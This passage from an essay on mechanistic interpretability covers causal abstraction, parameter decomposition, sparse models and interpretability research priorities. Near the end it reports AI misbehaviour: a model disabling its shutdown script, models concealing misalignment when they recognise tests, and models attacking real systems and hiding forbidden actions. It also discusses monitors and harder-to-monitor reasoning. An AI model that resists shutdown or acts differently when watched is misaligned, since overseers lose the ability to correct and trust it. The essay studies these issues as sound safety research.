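A strict symbol system also lets a whole structure fill a position in another structure, to any depth. The evidence for this kind of nesting is much weaker than the evidence for binding. McCoy and colleagues' sentences contained relative clauses, but the formula gave each position inside a clause its own role from a fixed list and did not treat the clause as a unit that could contain other clauses. Tensor products can represent such nesting, but this study did not use them to do so.

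Almost all the operations that researchers have traced in these studies find a match and copy what is there. Copying is the easiest operation to make independent of the values, because attention heads use separate matrices to decide where to look and what to copy. A symbol system also needs operations that combine values, such as multiplying two numbers or choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject.

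DISCOVER can't show whether such operations follow rules. Each vector that GPT-OSS receives from the formula for −2 + 3 × −4 is a sum of separate contributions from the numbers and signs. The contribution of 3 is the same whatever number comes after it, so the sum can't contain the product of 3 and −4. GPT-OSS has to multiply them later, at the positions where it writes its answer, and the formula doesn't describe that multiplication.

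The model could do that multiplication with a general procedure or with many narrow rules that each recognize certain combinations of values. Such rules could take their inputs from perfectly bound variables, just as the neurons that look like separate heuristics in the addition studies could take theirs from a well-organized helix.

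## When an algorithm counts as what the network computes

Researchers would need a standard for what counts as finding a general procedure to tell whether GPT-OSS multiplies with one or with many narrow rules. Studies of transformers have used quite different standards. Some compared only the outputs of a network and a program, some replaced activations with the values a formula predicted, and some swapped activations between prompts. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a program, and they found that almost anything meets an undemanding standard.

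### How a rock could run a program

Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A. A rock lying in the sun also changes from moment to moment. If we say that its physical state at noon stands for A, its state a second later for B, and its state a second after that for A again, the rock has run the program. The same matching works for longer programs and for anything else that keeps changing. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind, now called triviality arguments. If running a program requires only some way to match a system's states to the program's, we learn nothing about a brain by saying that it runs a certain program.

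David Chalmers replied that a program describes more than one sequence of states. It also determines what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state, which our labels for the rock do not specify. He also required a system to have a separate part for each component of the program's state, with the parts affecting one another as the program specifies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this debate to research on neural networks, where such conditions are unusually easy to test because researchers can set any activation to any value and see what the network does.

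### Swapping one intermediate result

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's requirement into an experiment. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), scientists have also used the theory to analyse weather patterns and human brains. For a neural network, it works like this:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network, with a rule that translates the activations there into values of the variable.
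3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the activations of one part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if someone had copied the variable's value in the algorithm.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap has the predicted effect.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at a certain location. For the input 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, we run the network on 4, 5, 6 and copy the activations at that location into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the location then holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the original 3 to get 12.

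That result would not be enough, as the table shows. A location that held b + c would also produce 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Changing the other input to 4, 5, 9 separates the two possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| the final total | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

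Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

The matching in step 2 is harder than it looks, because networks rarely keep one variable in one set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two neurons,

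h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we match h₁ to p and h₂ to q. We start with p = 0 and q = 1, and copy h₁ from a run in which both are 1. The answer should become "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54.

The swap failed because each neuron mixes both inputs. Together the neurons hold the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, swap the first coordinate and rotate it forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed a method that uses gradient descent to search for a rotation under which the swaps work.

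One experiment applied this method to a small network that had learned a task from psychology. The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The swaps worked every time for an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

A perfect score on the swaps doesn't guarantee that a network represents the proposed variable. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers found what looked like a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". All the swaps worked, but the researchers could split this variable into one part for each word. The model had therefore stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The variables in the equality network did not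 split in this way.

### When the map does the work

The theory doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be as simple as a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, so passing the test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

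The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. Because of the first condition, an activation identifies the input it came from, so a complicated enough map can in effect contain a table of what the algorithm would do with every input. The map can then replace the activation with one that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The swap succeeds, but the map is carrying out the algorithm instead of the network. This is a version of the rock argument that meets Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened otherwise.

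Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice, using Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm finds which name is repeated and outputs the other. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, nearly all the swaps worked even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps worked well only in models that had learned the task.

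### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious response, but it doesn't fully remove the problem. Even with linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found cases in which the swaps succeeded more often than the network itself got the task right. The restriction is reasonable because later layers can easily use information that a linear step can extract, and linear maps have worked for many variables in language models. But nobody has shown that networks must store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length.

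Another response is to require a map to work on inputs it was not fitted to. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained new names, whereas a real mechanism for tracking repeated names should work whatever the names are.

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue for a requirement of this kind, but they separate it from the question of implementation. A machine could find the answer to the equality task in a single step and also record whether the first pair matches. It would never compare the second pair separately, but the answer and the record together determine whether that pair matches, so a permissive map can treat the second comparison as an intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that such a machine implements the step-by-step algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone with the right map could still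 control its output through the algorithm's variables. But they don't think this kind of implementation explains much.

Geiger and colleagues mainly want an explanation to predict what happens in new cases. If a child uses the step-by-step algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A map that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether language models will correctly answer unusual versions of a question, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

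They also mention that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding some of the maps that the theorem guarantees. But this happened with only one of the three algorithms tested on the equality task. The other two aligned almost perfectly at every layer.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another is to check for "a without b" or "b without a".

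The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively, and they found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret a subnetwork's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also tested two algorithms by swapping activations. Both passed, and in total there were 159 ways to match them to the network so that every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted.

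Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of subnetwork interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output.

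These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but the location matters little if we only want to know which algorithm the network runs. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so the tests covered few distinct cases. An explanation of a language model has to pass far more varied tests. Still, nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models, and even for XOR, preferring the simplest explanation left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation to predict or control a network.

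### Testing every step

A stricter standard checks the intermediate steps as well as the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) treats a description of a network as a sequence of steps and tests each step in two ways. The description must predict the network's internal state after the step, and replacing the network's activations with the ones the description implies must leave the output unchanged. The description must pass both tests for each step alone and for the whole chain of steps from the input, because small errors can add up. This gives four axioms, each with a measurable error rate.

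They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With five variables, there are only 32 choices. The model was right on 99.76% of new problems.

The model's first layer collects the two parts of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to problems that particular choices satisfy, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. It solves the problem by trying the possible choices in parallel.

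Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any choice from a certain set satisfies the problem. The detailed one uses decision trees, which also account for choices that make a neuron less active.

| Error rate | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 31% | 18% |
| Output after replacing the neurons' activations | 0.3% | 1.3% |

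The simple description predicts the model's answers better than the detailed one does, but it is worse at predicting how the model reaches them, so a test of outputs alone would have favoured the wrong description. The detailed description isn't fully right either, although a problem counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons differs from the prediction. The researchers got the low error rates for outputs only by setting the active neurons to a high value. Without this, up to a quarter of the answers changed, so the answer depends on how active a neuron is, which neither description covers.

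Palumbo and colleagues also retested Nanda and colleagues' Clock account of modular addition. It passed all four axioms with no errors, but only when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the answer. When they required the values in the middle step to agree to one decimal place, the account was wrong every time. Applying the axioms therefore still requires someone to judge which differences between internal states matter.

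### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another approach tests whether two networks work the same way, without specifying how they work. Sun and Toneva proposed such a test in March 2026. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. If two networks share an algorithm, each network's internal vectors should be about as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants. The score ranges from 0, if the networks can always be told apart by their vectors, to 1, if they never can.

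The test recognized when transformers built from the six hand-written programs shared the same program. It also detected how closely two different algorithms were related. Different programs that both start by sorting the list scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting program compared with a counting program averaged 0.01.

They then compared language models on sentences that repeat one of two names, like the one about Juana and Kristi. Models from the GPT-2 family scored high with one another, as did models from the Pythia family, but scores between the families averaged only 0.13. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion by analyzing the models by hand. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter, and for these models Sun and Toneva took that from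 the earlier studies. Méloux and colleagues found that several different choices may qualify as the important parts.

### Keeping what recurs

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (February 2026), Schiffman proposed that researchers should explain only what independently trained models have in common, since the rest may be an accident of one training run. The method searches a layer's activations for directions that both vary with the input and affect the output. A small set of these directions is called a core if the model can still do the task with only them and drops to about chance without them.

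Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain had four states in a ring, and at each step it either stayed in the same state, with probability 75%, or moved to the next state around the ring. The best possible predictor would be right 75% of the time, and all three models reached 74.8%.

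The models' weights were almost entirely different, but each model had a core of three dimensions out of 64. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core and fell to between 24% and 26% without it. The three models' cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but their contents matched closely after a change of coordinates.

Schiffman then fitted a linear rule to how each core changes from one token to the next, and compared its eigenvalues with the chain's. Eigenvalues describe how a linear rule stretches and rotates vectors when applied repeatedly, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Apart from the eigenvalue 1 that every Markov chain has, the chain's are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. The cores had the same complex pair, and their third eigenvalues were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. So the models had learned the same dynamics in different coordinates. Random three-dimensional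 subspaces failed these tests.

In transformers trained on modular addition, the cores contained rotations, as expected from the Clock algorithm, but different models used different frequencies. With further training under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, although the number needed to do the task hardly changed. The networks had stored the same calculation many times. Some of the many explanations Méloux and colleagues found may also reflect real duplicate calculations within a network.

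The language models were GPT-2 in three sizes, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, with 124 million to 32 billion weights. In all six, a single direction in a late layer largely determined whether the model wrote a singular or a plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. When Schiffman reversed the direction throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal". The positions of prompts along this direction were correlated across model families, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.94.

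This core is more like a variable than an algorithm. It shows that the models store grammatical number in a simple form before they predict a verb, but not how they identify "key" as the subject.

The task with two names has more than one step. For this task, Schiffman found two linked cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions. Keeping only these cores preserved the right answer, and reversing either one switched the answer to the other name. A linear rule predicted how a change in the earlier core would affect the later one. When applied to a different model from the one it was fitted to, a rule explained 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for a rule fitted to that model.

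GPT-2 therefore seems to share a mechanism for this task with much newer models, while Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 differs from Pythia. These results are compatible because Schiffman did not test Pythia and the methods compare models at different levels of detail. Two networks can use different components to pass on the same information in the same order.

Finding the same mechanism in many models can't show whether it is an algorithm or a heuristic, though. Models trained on similar text could easily learn the same heuristics. A mechanism can also be an algorithm without being common, as when one network runs the Pizza algorithm while most others run the Clock.

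### Which findings hold up

Findings do best under stricter standards when researchers used a simple map, predicted the effect of an intervention in advance, and tested that prediction on cases they had not used to find the mechanism. Induction heads qualify because they continue patterns of random tokens. The labels that Feng and Steinhardt found on people and countries, which they could swap by adding and subtracting one vector, also qualify.

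The tensor product description of GPT-OSS by McCoy and colleagues also uses a linear map. It still fit on new combinations in every task except arithmetic, where a good fit may be due more to the formula than to the model. The Clock remains a good account of the network Nanda and colleagues studied, at the level of detail that affects its answers, but not of modular addition networks in general.

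The evidence is mixed on whether the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers are what those models compute. Their method starts from the model's weights, which limits how much the program can differ from what the model does. But it then removes every line whose absence has little effect on the output, and the 2-SAT case shows that a description can get the outputs right and the internal states wrong. On at least one task, separately trained models all yielded the same program, which gives some support to the extracted program.

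Claims that rest on a characteristic pattern are less secure, because other methods could produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues' claim that language models combine permutations in pairs is one example. The evidence about addition in large models is mixed. GPT-J probably does represent numbers as a helix, since interventions on the helix had nearly the predicted effect, but how it combines two numbers is still a guess. Researchers have only partly confirmed the paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

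The same doubts apply to the heuristics view. Switching off neurons that respond to a range of answers shows that the model depends on them, but a different description of those neurons might pass the same test, as the overlap between the heuristics and the helix suggests. It is also hard to show that a model has no intermediate result such as a carried 1. A search with linear maps could miss a result that the model stores in some other way, while a search with unrestricted maps would find a carried 1 in almost any network that adds correctly.

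## What the answer means for understanding models from the inside

Researchers study the internals of language models partly to predict what the models will do in untested situations. How well this can work depends on which of the three views is right.

If a model runs short programs, a researcher could extract one and check it like any other code. For example, Huang and colleagues recovered a bracket-matching program from a small transformer. The program uses the shares of opening and closing brackets in the string so far, and in a very long string, one unclosed bracket barely changes those shares. A researcher who reads the program can therefore predict, without running the model on long strings, that a model with limited precision will make mistakes once the strings are long enough.

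If a model holds symbolic structures, a researcher could read which value it has linked to which variable, and change the link. Feng and Steinhardt did a small version of this with edits that made a model mix up where Alice and Bob live. If an assistant handled payments for several customers, a monitor could check which account it had linked to which customer before any money moved. Reading the link would not reveal what the model is about to do with it, though.

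If a model combines heuristics, an explanation that predicts every answer may have to be about as large as the model. Researchers would then have to rely on statistical summaries, such as the average drop in accuracy that Nikankin and colleagues measured when they switched off the neurons for one arithmetic pattern. Such an average doesn't guarantee how the model will handle the next input, especially an unusual one.

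Limited depth helps researchers on any of these views. When a task needs more sequential steps than a model's opaque serial depth allows, the model has to write some of them down, so the text contains part of the explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

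### Taking the weights apart

Most of the methods described so far start from a model's activations. Parameter decomposition starts from its weights and tries to split them into parts that each do one small job. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a complete, though small, language model. Their version works like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. A subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction, and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms in superposition.
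2. Train a second network to estimate, at every token, how necessary each subcomponent is on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken or switch off the unnecessary subcomponents in many different combinations, and measure how much the model's output changes. Some combinations are random. An optimizer chooses the others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the estimates until the output changes little, while as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary.

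The third step is stricter than a common test for subnetworks, which removes everything outside the subnetwork at once. Suppose one part of a model raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the common test would treat them as irrelevant. Braun and colleagues count both as necessary, because removing either one alone would change the output.

A decomposition can also pass a weak test with parts that the model doesn't have. It could replace one general mechanism with hundreds of narrow ones, each made for a few inputs, and switch on only the one that fits. The output would look right. If the network really contained these narrow parts, switching some of the others back on shouldn't disrupt the output, but their contributions would add up to a vector that is too long and points the wrong way. Reproducing the output with everything else removed is therefore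 not enough to validate a subnetwork, though these arguments don't show that any particular published one is wrong.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights, and the researchers had trained it on ordinary text. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but only about 10,000 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Many have a recognizable function. In the second attention layer, for example, one subcomponent of the key matrix responds to the word "it", and one in the query matrix responds to forms of "to be". Most subcomponents of these two matrices have weights in every attention head, which suggests that researchers who analyse one head at a time may be seeing only parts of mechanisms.

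The number of subcomponents in use also stayed about the same when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many. With transcoders, the kind of imitation network that Anthropic used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger dictionary produced more features, and they were narrower. The stable count is some evidence that the subcomponents reflect divisions in the model and not just the settings of the method.

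The decomposition is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. An earlier method scored 10% after replacing just one layer of GPT-4, so this result is better than it sounds. The output held up reasonably well against a search for damaging combinations that ran for 20 optimization steps, but a 160-step search destroyed it. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but how much it should withstand remains an open question. As a practical test, they used the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

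### Training a model to be readable

Another approach is to train a model whose mechanisms are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced the vast majority of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They object to methods that first translate a model into more readable features, because the subnetworks these methods find may partly reflect the translation.

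For each of several narrow tasks, the researchers then removed parts of the model until only the smallest subnetwork that still reached a set level of performance remained. Their main result, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*, was that these subnetworks were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. In their own post about the work, the researchers say many of the subnetworks are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, down to individual neurons. They also acknowledge that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers will probably never build their most capable models this way.

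*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, confirmed the main results but found evidence that the small subnetworks do not compute their answers the way the full sparse model does. The simple description of Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network had the same fault. Even a perfectly faithful subnetwork would be evidence only about sparse models, because an ordinary model, which can use all its weights, may do the task differently.

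In July 2026, another team tested whether single weights have a describable purpose across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. For each weight, they found the inputs on which removing it changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short description of those inputs, which counted only if it also held for new text. Between 12% and 31% of the weights passed in sparse transformers, which are designed to be readable, and fewer did in ordinary ones. The weights that failed could still belong to a describable mechanism, just as a logic gate may have no purpose that can be stated briefly even though the processor it belongs to runs a simple program.

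### How long a full account would be

The most direct evidence on length comes from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to read this model the way one reads a program. They wrote out the direct connections between its input tokens, positions, MLP features and output tokens, about 331 million in all. The model stores these connections in compressed form, since all of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

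Many of these connections are by-products of the compression. When the model has read most of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has to predict the final "E", its strongest direct connection from the preceding token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection exists because connections have to share the same few dimensions, and it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. Someone who read the largest connections as the model's rules would be badly misled.

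Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, the usual unit for this error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But removing 70% still leaves about 100 million connections, more than 30 times the number of weights in the model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would reduce that number.

Parameter decomposition gives a similar result. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, which together have 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. Ten thousand subcomponents therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million weights. Any one prediction can be explained briefly because it needs only about 2% of the subcomponents, but an explanation of the whole model is little or no shorter than the original weights unless the subcomponents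 can be summarized in words.

The heuristics view would lead one to expect a full account of a language model to be enormous, but an enormous account is weak evidence for that view, because a model also has to store information. A program that looks up capital cities can have two lines of code and still need a list of every country. Vocabulary, irregular verbs and facts about the world could likewise make the account enormous even if every procedure in the model were a short algorithm.

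In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata is much more hopeful about finding the parts. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, and that the neurons of modern networks are mostly legible without any decomposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used cruder tools on an older model. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated things turn out to have developed step by step. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

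Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If they are roughly right, researchers can skip a resource-intensive and error-prone step. But interpretable neurons would not settle whether models use algorithms or heuristics. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that detects the Titanic, and a model made of a great many such detectors is close to what the heuristics view describes. To find an algorithm, researchers also have to show how the detectors' outputs depend on one another.

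A second Goodfire post reported that most neuron activations hardly matter at any given moment. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of them in one type of model raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. The same reply notes that researchers originally wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. An average over a test set is weak evidence about such situations, because an activation that is useless on nearly all text could still determine what the model does in a rare case.

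### The turn away from complete explanation

For several years, an explicit goal of interpretability research was to explain models completely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the aim as "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's workings. A 2025 position paper, *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, proposed the more selective goal of systematically studying which algorithms language models learn and how the models build them from simpler operations. Researchers would start with candidate algorithms, such as known methods of searching a graph, and then look for signs of them in attention patterns and internal vectors. This approach assumes that models contain algorithms worth finding, but it doesn't require explaining the whole model.

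Google DeepMind's team went further in its December 2025 post and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It worked for months on making the features reproduce the activations more accurately, without learning what that accuracy was good for. When it finally tried practical tasks, the features helped researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for. But classifiers built on the features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, though the team had predicted they would.

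The DeepMind team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognized that they were tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a vector representing this awareness, then subtracted it from the model's activations. After that, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognizes a test to get this result, but without that knowledge the result is harder to interpret. The vector might have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour directly. The DeepMind team doubts this, but an account of the mechanism would be a better reason to rule it out.

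Critics object that useful understanding often comes from research with no practical target. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its likely effects within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods are judged on task performance against methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, but its claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good. The team expects curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers like that kind of work best.

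Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think and generalize. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about urgency, such as the need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

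Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If models can fit more steps into a forward pass, the text shows less of their reasoning and researchers depend more on activations.

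Anthropic has had more success with translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the text must contain more information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

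Such a description is closer to probing than to finding an algorithm, because it can report what a vector represents without explaining how the model computed that vector or what the model will do next. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that the describing model can invent things, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the text.

### Evidence about models, or about the cost of finding out

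One could read these changes of direction as settling the question in favor of the heuristics view. Two of the field's best-equipped teams spent years looking for compact mechanisms, then stopped aiming for a complete account. The DeepMind team holds a version of the heuristics view itself. In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as only partly legible. The legible part accounts for the main features of what a model does, but the model's performance also depends on many "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". The team thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest.

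But according to the same footnote, this belief was not the deciding reason for the change. The team mainly argues that partial understanding is already useful and that safety doesn't require complete understanding. That argument would be just as good if models consisted entirely of short programs that were hard to find. Lindsey's argument from urgency doesn't depend on how models compute either.

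Some of the obstacles are also problems with the tools. The DeepMind team mentions self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one, so an important part can look unimportant. Even a network with a tidy algorithm could do this. The modular addition network would have looked disordered to anyone who didn't think of sines and cosines, but it was already using its five frequencies before Nanda and colleagues found them.

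Larger sparse autoencoders find concepts in a model that smaller ones miss, so what the smaller ones leave out is not just noise. This is consistent with the model having a long tail of specific content, but that content could be facts and vocabulary as easily as heuristics.

A more informative experiment would hold knowledge constant. Researchers could take one narrow skill in a large model, such as adding two-digit numbers, and extend their description of it until the description predicted nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. If the model runs an algorithm, the description should eventually stop growing, and the same few steps should account for new inputs. If it combines heuristics, each further gain in accuracy should require more rules, until the description is as long as the list of sums.
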